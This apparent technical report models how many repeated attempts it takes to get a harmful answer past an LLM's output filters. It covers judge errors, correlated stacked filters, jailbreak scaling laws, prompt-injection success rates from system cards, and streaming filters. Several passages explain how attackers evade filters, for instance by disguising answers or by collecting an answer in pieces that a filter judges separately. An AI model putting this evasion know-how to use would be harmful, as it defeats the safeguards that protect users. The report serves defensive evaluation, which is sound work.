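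In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix the logits of the original Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that has lost its tendency to refuse, and they sample each token from the mixture. Let α be the original model's share, so that α = 1 is the original model. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls in roughly a straight line as α rises. So they measure the rate where it is high enough to measure by sampling and extend the line to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line would give an estimate of 1 in 100,000 at α = 1.

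The straight line was observed in one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold elsewhere. Small errors in the slope also grow as the line is extended. In my example, a line 10% less steep beyond α = 0.7 would end at 2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The 30-fold saving in the title refers to a sorting task. Among prompts with no compliance in 100 draws, the method had to pick out those with at least one in 100,000. Good sorting doesn't guarantee that the estimated rates are right. The method works with any pass/fail check on the output, so an evaluator could include the filter in the check and estimate S, but would need to test again whether the line is straight.

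Two other methods don't need the unsafe version. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause partway through the answers, use the model's internal activations to guess which beginnings are heading toward a failure, and devote more of the remaining samples to those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related technique from particle physics simulations, also guided by activations. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a provider has but an outside tester of a commercial system usually doesn't.

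### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods depend on a judge to say which answers are harmful. Nguyen and colleagues write the rate that a judge reports as

reported rate = (share of harmful answers it catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly marks) × (1 − α)

where α here is the true rate. When α is tiny, the second term dominates.

Even a much better judge than the one in the earlier 39.5% example will mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one given enough attempts. If it makes this mistake on one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one mistake when testing a completely safe system is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. An evaluator who trusted this judge would report that 63% of requests had got a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts, even though every answer was harmless.

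The experiment by Angell and colleagues, with 10,000 draws per request, could have the same problem. A judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful could by itself produce a 63% success rate, about what they reported for Qwen. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which makes that explanation less likely. If it had wrongly marked more than about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's answers, errors alone would have pushed the figure above 17.9%. The error rate could still be higher for other models, whose answers may be harder to judge than plain refusals.

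The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. In the earlier Llama 2 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% by a model judge. The gap was wider for one family of attacks, which succeeded on 96.0% of requests by keyword matching and 2.7% by the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues also read 50 final answers from one of the target models and found that 31 merely restated the request.

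Judges also make mistakes in the other direction. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same text to their judge more than once and got a different verdict in 4.7% of pairs. They also had a person label 618 responses, most of them chosen because they were hard for the judge. By that person's labels, 85% of the responses the judge marked as successes were real successes, and the judge caught 69% of all real successes.

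A judge model with safety training sometimes refuses to grade a response, and it is most likely to refuse the most harmful ones. In the same study, the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second judge found 167 of those harmful. Counting the refusals as harmless would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. In Anthropic's public demo in 2025, the automatic grader refused about 1% of submissions overall, but 10% on one of the eight questions.

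Correcting the reported rate by solving the formula for α works badly when α is small. In the earlier example with S = 0.0002, suppose the judge marks 0.10% of harmless answers as harmful, but the evaluator believes the figure is 0.11%. The corrected estimate is then less than half the true value. Measuring the judge's error rate that precisely would take roughly 100,000 hand-labeled harmless answers.

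Having a person check every success the judge reports takes much less work, about six checks per 5,000 attempts in that example. This removes the false successes but leaves the missed successes, which matter less. A judge that catches 69% of harmful answers makes the estimated number of attempts only 1.45 times too high.

### Passed answers that are wrong

Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many items on a technical checklist as an answer from a model without safeguards. A stricter cutoff would lower h, and therefore S. In the 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* red-teaming exercise, no participant got answers to all ten questions at half the detail of an unrestricted model, and none got answers to more than six at a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's.

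A checklist measures how detailed an answer is, so a wrong answer can still score well. This is a particular problem for attacks that make the model disguise its answer from the filter, because the disguise makes the task harder for the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguise the answer.

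GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If we assume that the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the three scores correspond to knowing about 66%, 32% and 10% of the answers. An attacker who wants correct answers then has a smaller success probability:

S for correct answers = h × m × share of passed harmful answers that are correct

With h = 0.02 and m = 0.01, a correct harmful answer takes about 7,600 attempts without disguise. If the disguise changed nothing else, it would take about 15,600 attempts under the milder attack and 51,000 under the harsher one. But attackers disguise answers to raise m. If m rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the figures would fall to about 1,560 and 5,100, both below the 7,600 needed without disguise. To reduce the number of attempts, the milder attack has to at least double m, and the harsher one has to raise it nearly sevenfold.

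The loss of accuracy matters more when a project needs many correct answers and the attacker can't tell which ones are correct. If errors on different questions are independent, an attacker who takes the first passing answer to each of ten questions would get all ten right about 1.5% of the time without disguise, and about once in 90,000 tries with the milder disguise.

I wouldn't rely on these numbers for a safety case. They come from harmless exam questions and an older model, and the two attacks differ by 17 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from that gap that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

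### Two or more filters

Providers often use several filters and block an answer if any one of them objects. A harmful answer then gets through only if all of them miss it. For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the combined miss rate is

m = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same answers. For two filters that each miss 5%, the correlation matters enormously:

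| Correlation ρ | Combined miss rate | Harmful answers per success | Attempts at h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 400 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 138 | 6,900 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 38 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two filters' misses makes the expected number of attempts about two thirds lower than a designer would predict by multiplying the miss rates. The safest way to measure m for the pair is to run both filters on the same harmful answers and count the ones that both miss.

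Correlations from separate tests are hard to interpret, as Alotaibi and Ahmed show. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model, and attacked each one separately with the same 100 harmful requests. For pairs that didn't include the guard model, a large classifier trained to spot harmful content, the correlation in which requests got through ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When they attacked the model twice with no safeguard, the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the correlation between safeguards. The experiment therefore can't show whether the safeguards share weaknesses or fail independently.

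A correlation between two filters' misses across different requests doesn't show whether they miss the same answers to one fixed prompt, which is what matters when someone keeps resending that prompt.

Most of the protection came from the guard model. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard and on 3% with the guard model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a different kind of attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget, the guard model let through 19%. A designer who had put 3% into the formula would have underestimated this rate by a factor of about six, even before accounting for the correlation.

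They also attacked the assembled stack directly. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of requests, while tests of the individual safeguards had predicted 47%. The full stack of seven refused 83% of the harmless counterpart prompts, more than the 60% predicted by adding up the individual safeguards' refusals. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates text, which affects the input to the others. An evaluator should test the assembled system, because tests of individual safeguards don't predict its results well.

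Combining filters that work differently may help. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on the model's activations with two language-model classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The small classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the other classifier's. Averaging the small classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. This is encouraging, but the rank correlation covers all scores, while the ρ in the formula depends only on the answers that each filter misses at its threshold.

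The two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built instead blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. The first classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the second, which uses more computing power. A harmful answer gets through if either stage misses it, so two stages that each miss 5% have a combined miss rate of 9.75% if their misses are independent. Correlation between the misses lowers the combined rate here, to 7.4% at ρ = 0.5. The design is meant to save computing power, and the first stage was made oversensitive so that it misses little. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

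### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

Some harmful answers may get past any filter. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that output filtering is sometimes computationally intractable. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on them. It assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

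A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens. The construction modifies an ordinary model by replacing these numbers with a time-lock puzzle that looks random, so the modified model's text looks like the ordinary model's. Anyone who recovers the puzzle from the text and spends long enough solving it can extract a hidden message. Ball and colleagues define harm by that message. No efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful answers from the ordinary model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

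In this case the filter has to pass harmful and harmless answers at nearly the same rate, so m is about 1 minus the false-alarm rate. A filter that blocks 0.1% of harmless answers would miss about 99.9% of harmful ones. The attacker would need about 1/h attempts, as if there were no filter. Tuning the threshold wouldn't help, since blocking a larger share of harmful answers would mean blocking about the same share of harmless ones.

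The theorem shows that such a model and such a definition of harm exist, but it gives no value of m for the models and filters in use today. Ball and colleagues ran a small experiment with real filters, using 1,097 jailbreak prompts and models fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. Of the answers to prompts that got past the input check, 59% to 67% passed Llama Guard 2 and 83% to 90% passed ShieldGemma. These rates are high, but they are evidence only about those two filters and don't depend on the existence of time-lock puzzles. They also count any harmless answers that passed, so the true miss rates may be lower.

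Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their result concerns answers whose harm shows only later, such as their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. If an expert can see the danger by reading the answer, the theorem sets no lower limit on m.

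## Checking whether repeated attempts are independent

The formulas for the mean, the median and the 95% budget assume that every attempt has the same chance S of success and that a failure doesn't affect the next attempt. This is often close to true for one fixed prompt at an ordinary temperature. But evaluators usually measure S as an average over many prompts and requests, and the formulas can be badly wrong when given that average. If S were 9% for every request, almost every request would get a harmful answer within 100 attempts, but if 9% is only the average and some requests are much harder than others, a quarter of them may have produced no harmful answer by then.

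### Where the correlation comes from

A deterministic filter that blocks an answer once will block it again if the model repeats it word for word. At temperatures near zero, such repeats are common, so a prompt works on nearly every attempt or on nearly none.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this problem by dividing the number of different answers by the number of attempts. After running into the problem themselves, the researchers reran all their experiments at a temperature of 1. In the main comparisons, the median request then had between 97 and 100 different answers per 100 attempts. A high ratio means few answers are exact repeats, but 100 refusals in 100 different wordings would also have a ratio of 1.

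A model may also refuse one request almost every time and answer another fairly often, so attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Wording has the same effect, because all attempts that use the same wording of a request share the same harmful rate and miss rate.

In all these cases, S varies from prompt to prompt, but attempts on any one prompt can still be independent. They are strictly dependent only if something else links them, such as a service that saves an answer and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives. Correlation between stacked filters is a separate issue because it concerns two verdicts on the same answer.

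### Why the average number of attempts can be infinite

Suppose S is 0.1 for one request and 0.001 for another. The requests take 10 and 1,000 attempts on average, so the average over both is 505. The average S is 0.0505, so an evaluator who inverts it would estimate about 20 attempts, which is too low by a factor of about 25.

The error always goes in this direction. Writing E for the average over requests, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

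1 = (E[√S × 1/√S])² ≤ E[S] × E[1/S]

so E[1/S] is at least 1/E[S]. The two are equal only if S is the same for every request.

How large the gap is depends on how S is distributed. Statisticians often describe a chance that varies between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, whose density at s is proportional to

s^(α−1) × (1 − s)^(β−1)

The average of S is α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have an S close to zero. The average of 1/S is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, the average of 1/S is infinite, because the integrand behaves like s^(α−2) near zero and the area under that curve is infinite.

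Each request still has a finite expected number of attempts. But the average across requests does not converge as an evaluator adds more of them, because eventually one is hard enough to outweigh all the others. In a real benchmark the average is finite, but it mostly reflects the hardest request or the number of attempts after which the evaluator gave up.

A system can be unsafe even when the average number of attempts needed to get a harmful answer is infinite. This is true in the example below, where half of the requests get a harmful answer within 18 attempts. The median and the success rate within N attempts are more useful than this average. The average S still works for the traffic forecasts described earlier, as long as the attempts are spread over requests as they were in the test.

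### The Beta-binomial law

Feng and colleagues built a forecasting method called SABER on the Beta distribution. To their coin-flip model, in which each request has its own fixed S, they add the assumption that these values follow a Beta distribution. The share of requests that survive N attempts, meaning that no attempt has produced a harmful answer, is then

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N))

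where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N this is close to

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the number of surviving requests by 10^(−α).

In one of their simulations, Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give an average S of 0.09. Here is the share of requests that survive under the exact formula, and the share that would survive if every request had that average S:

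| Attempts | Survive if S varies | Survive if S is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | practically none |

The large-N formula gives 26.8% at 100 attempts, which is already close. A test with only one attempt per request couldn't distinguish the two columns.

When S varies between requests, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds. After n failures on a request, this estimate is α/(α + β + n). In this example it starts at 1 in 11 and falls to 1 in 261 after 100 failures. The request's S hasn't changed, but a request that has failed 100 times is probably a hard one.

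The correlation between two attempts on the same request is 1/(α + β + 1), or 0.19 here. As a result, 100 attempts on one request estimate the average S only about as precisely as one attempt on each of five different requests. An evaluator with a fixed budget learns more about the average by testing more requests than by making more attempts on each.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, using 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. They fitted the law to 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that took each request's observed success rate as its true S.

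The baseline fails because it assigns an S of zero to any request with no success in 100 attempts, as if that request could never succeed. Its predictions were too low for 11 of the 12 combinations, which made the systems look safer than they were. In one case the baseline predicted 65% and SABER predicted 89%, while the measured rate was 88%.

The version of SABER behind these results starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses the fitted α only to extend it:

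predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

These tests don't cover attacks that rarely succeed, which is the case that matters most for a good output filter. All 12 measured success rates at 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%. With S around 0.0002, as in the earlier example, most requests would have no successes in 100 attempts, so there would be little data for the fit. The attack methods could also produce a new prompt for each attempt, so the results apply more to repeated attempts at the same request than to resending one fixed prompt.

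A success rate at one attempt can also rank systems wrongly. In the same study, one attack method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains that such rankings change because repeated sampling changes what the success rate estimates. With one attempt, the rate estimates the average S. With about 400, it is closer to the share of requests with a non-negligible S, since nearly all of those will have succeeded by then. That share can differ greatly between two filters with the same average S.

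### Curves from system cards

Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, include success rates for prompt injection at several attempt counts. In prompt injection, someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. These rates show whether one constant S can describe repeated attempts, but their values of S don't carry over to output filters because the tests don't measure how often harmful answers pass one.

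Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 plots results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. For newer models, Gray Swan worked with government institutes and AI developers on another benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives that benchmark's success rates within 1 and 15 attempts. The table compares the measured rates with those expected from the single-attempt rate if S were constant.

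| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, which is consistent with differences in difficulty. For a given average S, such differences can only lower the success rate within N attempts. A measured rate above the prediction would need another explanation, such as attackers who adapt.

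The Opus 4.5 figures don't fit a Beta distribution well either. One that matches the first two figures has an α of about 1.15 and predicts 85% at 100 attempts, still well above the measured 63%. Some scenarios seem much harder than that distribution implies, or many later attacks may fail for the same reasons as earlier ones.

Rounding can make this kind of test useless. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three models each have a success rate of 0.1% at one attempt on the older benchmark. Their rates at 100 attempts are 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%. A rate reported as 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and a constant S in that range gives a rate between 4.9% and 13.9% at 100 attempts. Publishing the number of successes and attempts would solve the problem.

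The cards also have tables that count how many scenarios had at least one success, which makes differences in difficulty easier to see. These three tests ran without extra safeguards:

| Test | Successful attempts | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken if S were constant | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
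| Mythos 5, browser use | 29.7% | 10 | 125 of 129 | 71 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where S was about 7.5%. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 2,600 attempts, so the overall average of 0.54% doesn't match the observed rate in any scenario.

Some attackers in these tests refine their attacks, which should make later attempts more successful. In the Opus 4.5 card, such an attacker succeeded on 0.3% of single attempts in coding tasks and in 10.0% of cases within 200 attempts. A constant S of 0.3% would give about 45%. Any improvement from refining the attacks was too small to offset the differences in difficulty between cases.

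Later models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the newer Gray Swan benchmark.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Researchers agree that S varies, but they disagree about what happens at large N. Under the power law of Feng and colleagues, 4.2% of requests survive 10,000 attempts in the example with α = 0.4. If the curve eventually becomes exponential, practically none may survive. An evaluator who has measured only 100 attempts can't tell which of the two curves the requests will follow.

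In Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), the shape depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have an S arbitrarily close to zero, the number of survivors follows a power law. If even the hardest requests keep some minimum chance of success, s₀, the survivors follow a power law times an exponential:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × (1 − s₀)^N

where C is a constant and ν is the exponent of the power law. With s₀ = 0.001, the exponential factor is about 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. It is easy to miss in a short test and overwhelming in a long one.

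Halder and colleagues report power-law growth without an attack, and faster growth when a strong attack raises S for even the hardest requests. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from a power law, while the curve for the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one. On this account, a strong attack on a weak model is most likely to produce the exponential.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the cause of the crossover. In his model, the logarithm of S follows a bell curve across requests. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises slowly as N grows. In his measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the surviving requests; with an exponent of 2, they would leave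 only 1%. A fixed exponent fitted to a short test would therefore predict too many survivors at larger N and make the system look safer than it is.

Biroli explains the crossover by the size of the benchmark. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once N is large enough for attempts to succeed on all the others, only that request matters, and its chance of surviving N attempts, (1 − S)^N, falls exponentially. When he repeated the analysis on random subsets of his 400 requests, larger subsets crossed over later. This is good evidence that his explanation holds for his data, but it can't show that a much larger collection of requests would have no minimum S.

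Both accounts may be right in their own settings. Biroli's model covers random alterations of a prompt, drawn the same way each time, and he excludes the kind of search-based attack for which Halder and colleagues report the crossover. A faulty judge could also produce a crossover, because its false successes give even a perfectly safe request an apparent S above zero.

Biroli's experiment separates two levels of sampling that most earlier work combines. For each request, he made N altered versions of the prompt and drew R completions from each. (He writes M for the number of completions, but this report uses M for the envelope constant.) The main experiment used 100 versions with 300 completions each. A separate run used 10,000 versions with one completion each, so he could compare forecasts from the main experiment with real results.

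He measured the forecasting error in the base-10 logarithm of the surviving share. His law had an error of 0.09 (a factor of about 1.2) on both of the Qwen models he tested this way. The Beta law of Feng and colleagues had errors of 0.22 (a factor of about 1.7) on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.29 (about 1.9) on the 7-billion-parameter one. The two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts on the smaller model, and began to differ in accuracy within a few hundred attempts on the larger one.

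The fitted spread of S also differs between models. For the larger Qwen model, S ranges from about 0.2% to 7% within one standard deviation of the middle request, but for the smaller one it ranges only from about 3% to 8%. A model with a wide spread has more easy requests that succeed early and more hard ones that keep failing after many attempts. Biroli concludes that, in his model, a wider spread makes a system weaker at small N and safer at large N.

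His evidence has serious limits. He tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using one main set of requests and only English. Most of the alterations required access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial system don't have. The judges were also weak. People who checked a sample of the completions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with only 14% of the main judge's "harmful" labels and 79% of a stricter judge's. His law still gave better forecasts than the Beta law with the stricter labels, so the curve's shape may be more reliable than the values of S. None of this work shows what the curve looks like for a large commercial model behind an output filter.

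### Why repeats of one prompt eventually add little

With two levels, the chance that a request survives every attempt is

(average of (1 − p)^R over versions of the prompt)^N

where p is the chance that one completion of a given version succeeds. If p were the same for every version, only the total number of attempts, N × R, would matter. When p varies, repeating one version gives less than the total suggests.

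Suppose that p is 0.3 for one version in ten and zero for the rest. Someone who picks a version at random and sends it once has a 3% chance of success. Sending it five times raises the chance to 8.3%, and ten times to 9.7%. More attempts can't raise it above 10%, because nine versions in ten never work. About ten attempts are usually enough to tell whether a version works.

In practice p is rarely exactly zero, so the gains from repeating shrink but don't stop. In Biroli's model, the chance that a version still hasn't worked eventually falls as a power of the number of repeats, R, with an exponent that differs between language models. His fitted values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct imply an exponent of about 0.14 for a typical request, so repeating one version ten times as often would lower that chance by only about 28%.

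Biroli also found that much of a version's chance of success is set before the model writes anything. He trained a probe on only the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict how well a version would do relative to other versions of the same request. On versions it hadn't seen, the probe explained 69% of the variation.

An evaluator should report the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt separately. Error bars for the whole benchmark should come from resampling prompts, each with all its answers, because resampling individual answers would treat correlated answers as independent.

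### A check to run

The most direct check is to fit a law to the first part of a test and see whether it predicts the rest.

1. Collect at least 100 requests and make 100 attempts on each, at the temperature that users get. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8 in their 100-repeat experiment because it was the default of the software that ran the model. Keep the text of every answer, and count how many are different.

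2. Using only the first 20 attempts on each request, compute the average S and the share of requests with at least one success. Then find the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. Standard statistical software can do this.

3. Predict the success rate within 100 attempts twice, once with the constant-S formula and once with SABER. Compare both predictions with the measured rate.

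Suppose the values from the earlier example are the true ones, and the test has 150 requests. About 52% of the requests would have a success within 20 attempts. With α = 0.4, SABER predicts

1 − 0.48 × (20/100)^0.4 ≈ 0.75

or 75% within 100 attempts. The constant-S formula predicts more than 99.9%. The expected rate is 74%, with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the test would reject a constant S and find nothing wrong with the Beta law.

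The stored answers also give the success rate at any smaller number of attempts without new sampling. If a request has D stored answers and k of them are successes, the chance that N answers picked at random include at least one success is

1 − (D − k choose N) / (D choose N)

Averaging this over requests gives a smoother curve than counting successes in the order they happened. *Depth, Not Breadth* warns that the formula is exact for the stored answers even if many of them are copies, so the different answers have to be counted first.

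If the measured rate is far below both predictions, the likely causes are repeated answers or a group of requests that almost never succeed. If the rate exceeds the constant-S prediction by more than sampling error, later attempts are succeeding more often than earlier ones, so the test isn't drawing from a fixed distribution. If SABER's prediction is close to the measured rate, the evaluator can refit it to all 100 attempts and extend the curve.

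A strong filter may leave too few successes to fit a law. The evaluator can then run the same check with the filter scoring answers but not blocking them, to test how much the harmful rate h varies between requests. The miss rate m needs to be compared across prompts separately, because a law that fits h may not fit h × m.

The number of requests also limits the forecast's accuracy. When Feng and colleagues reduced their set from 159 requests to 40, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. Their results support forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000, at least for systems that fail often. For 10,000 attempts, an evaluator should report the forecasts from both the Beta law and Biroli's law, since the predicted shares of surviving requests can differ by a factor of two or more.

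## Filters that check an answer while it is being written

The cost model so far assumes a filter that reads the complete answer before giving a verdict. Chat products usually display text as the model writes it, so a filter that waited for the last word would either come too late or keep the user waiting. A streaming filter checks the answer as it grows, after every token or after longer segments such as sentences. When it objects, the system has three options:

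- It can stop the answer.
- It can remove the offending token and have the model pick another.
- It can back up to an earlier point in the text and redraw from there.

The process is rejection sampling of whole answers only if the filter stops a flagged answer and generation restarts from the same prompt. The expected number of attempts is then still 1/S. An answer gets through if it passes every check, so the miss rate m is the share of harmful answers that reach the end without a flag. Backing up changes the amount of computation needed, and removing tokens changes both that amount and the mix of answers that users receive.

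### Restarting or redrawing one segment

Suppose a harmful answer has n segments, and each passes the filter with probability a, independently of the others. All of them pass with probability aⁿ, so someone who starts over after every block needs 1/aⁿ attempts on average. If the system keeps the segments that passed and redraws only the one that failed, each segment takes 1/a draws and the whole answer takes n/a. For an answer of 20 segments:

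| Chance that a segment passes | Attempts with full restarts | Segments written, stopping at the first block | Segments written, finishing every attempt | Segments written, redrawing only failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 36 | 56 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 87 | 429 | 1,735 | 25 |
| 0.5 | about 1 million | about 2.1 million | about 21 million | 40 |

The third column follows from the fact that the model writes segment k only if the first k − 1 segments passed. The average attempt therefore contains

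1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a)

segments, which is 4.9 out of 20 at a = 0.8. Multiplying by 87 attempts gives about 429. Stopping early saves the provider three quarters of the computing, but it saves the attacker the same share of the waiting and of any charge per token. The number of attempts and the number of blocks stay the same.

Restarting after each rejection takes many attempts because the tokens' chances of passing multiply, whereas the extra draws from redrawing single tokens only add up. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in text that has to follow a grammar. On one programming task, Llama-3.1-8B often assigned 2% to 8% of its probability to tokens that broke the rules. At 4% per token, only 1.7% of 100-token texts would be valid, so getting a valid text would take about 59 attempts with restarts. Redrawing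 single tokens would take about 104 token draws in total, compared with 100 if none were rejected.

Redrawing is cheap because the filter never reconsiders a segment that has passed. The same arithmetic applies to any system that lets a user collect an answer in pieces and judges each piece afresh, so a designer should have the filter score the whole exchange each time. Suppose that, with everything so far in view, the filter passes the first harmful segment with probability 0.8, the second with 0.8², the third with 0.8³, and so on. Redrawing then takes

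1/0.8 + 1/0.8² + … + 1/0.8²⁰ ≈ 429

draws, exactly as many as restarting with early stops. A real filter won't follow this pattern, but any filter that becomes more suspicious as harmful material accumulates will take away some of the saving.

Assuming that segments pass independently can make a filter look much more effective than it is. Suppose a filter misses 80% of harmful answers entirely and catches the other 20% at the first segment. It passes each segment 80% of the time, but an attacker needs only 1.25 attempts on average, instead of the 87 that independence would imply for a 20-segment answer. An evaluator should therefore run the streaming filter on complete harmful answers and count those with no flag, rather than estimate the miss rate by raising the per-segment pass rate to the power n.

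### Why removing tokens changes the answers

Researchers call the second option constrained decoding. At each step the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and draws the next token from those. Every answer satisfies the rule on the first try, but the answers follow a different distribution from the one rejection sampling produces.

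Take a model that begins with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. The filter passes 1% of the continuations of A and all the continuations of B. With whole-answer rejection, the share of delivered answers that begin with A is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 8%

Token removal produces A 90% of the time. The program allows A at the first step because some continuations of A pass the filter. Once the model has written A, it is restricted to the 1% of continuations that pass.

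Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues give the general correction. To match whole-answer rejection, the program must multiply each token's probability by the chance that an answer continuing from that token will be valid, then rescale. Token removal sets this chance to 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely.

This can be dangerous in a safety filter. Suppose A is the start of a compliant answer, B is a refusal, and half of the continuations of A that pass the filter are harmful. With stopping and restarting, the probability that an attempt yields a harmful answer is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0045, or about once in 222 attempts. With token removal it rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because the filter misses the same harmful answers but the model is more likely to produce them.

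*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example of this distortion in code completion. A programmer needs the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library. The model gives 57.44% of its probability to "matrix_rank", which this version no longer has, and 19.21% to the correct replacement, "linalg.matrix_rank". It gives only 0.20% to "matrix_power", which does something else. Token removal allows the model to begin with "matrix", because valid functions start that way, but then forbids "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. As a result, the model writes "matrix_power" 57.70% of the time.

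Removing tokens can also lead to a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may be longer than five letters. A model writing about the cost of a home loan can follow the rule at every step until it reaches "mortg", with no sensible way to continue.

### Ways to correct the distortion, and their cost

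Several algorithms are designed to produce the same distribution as whole-answer rejection while discarding less text. Their developers built them for grammars and program code, but a provider could consider using the same ideas in a safety filter.

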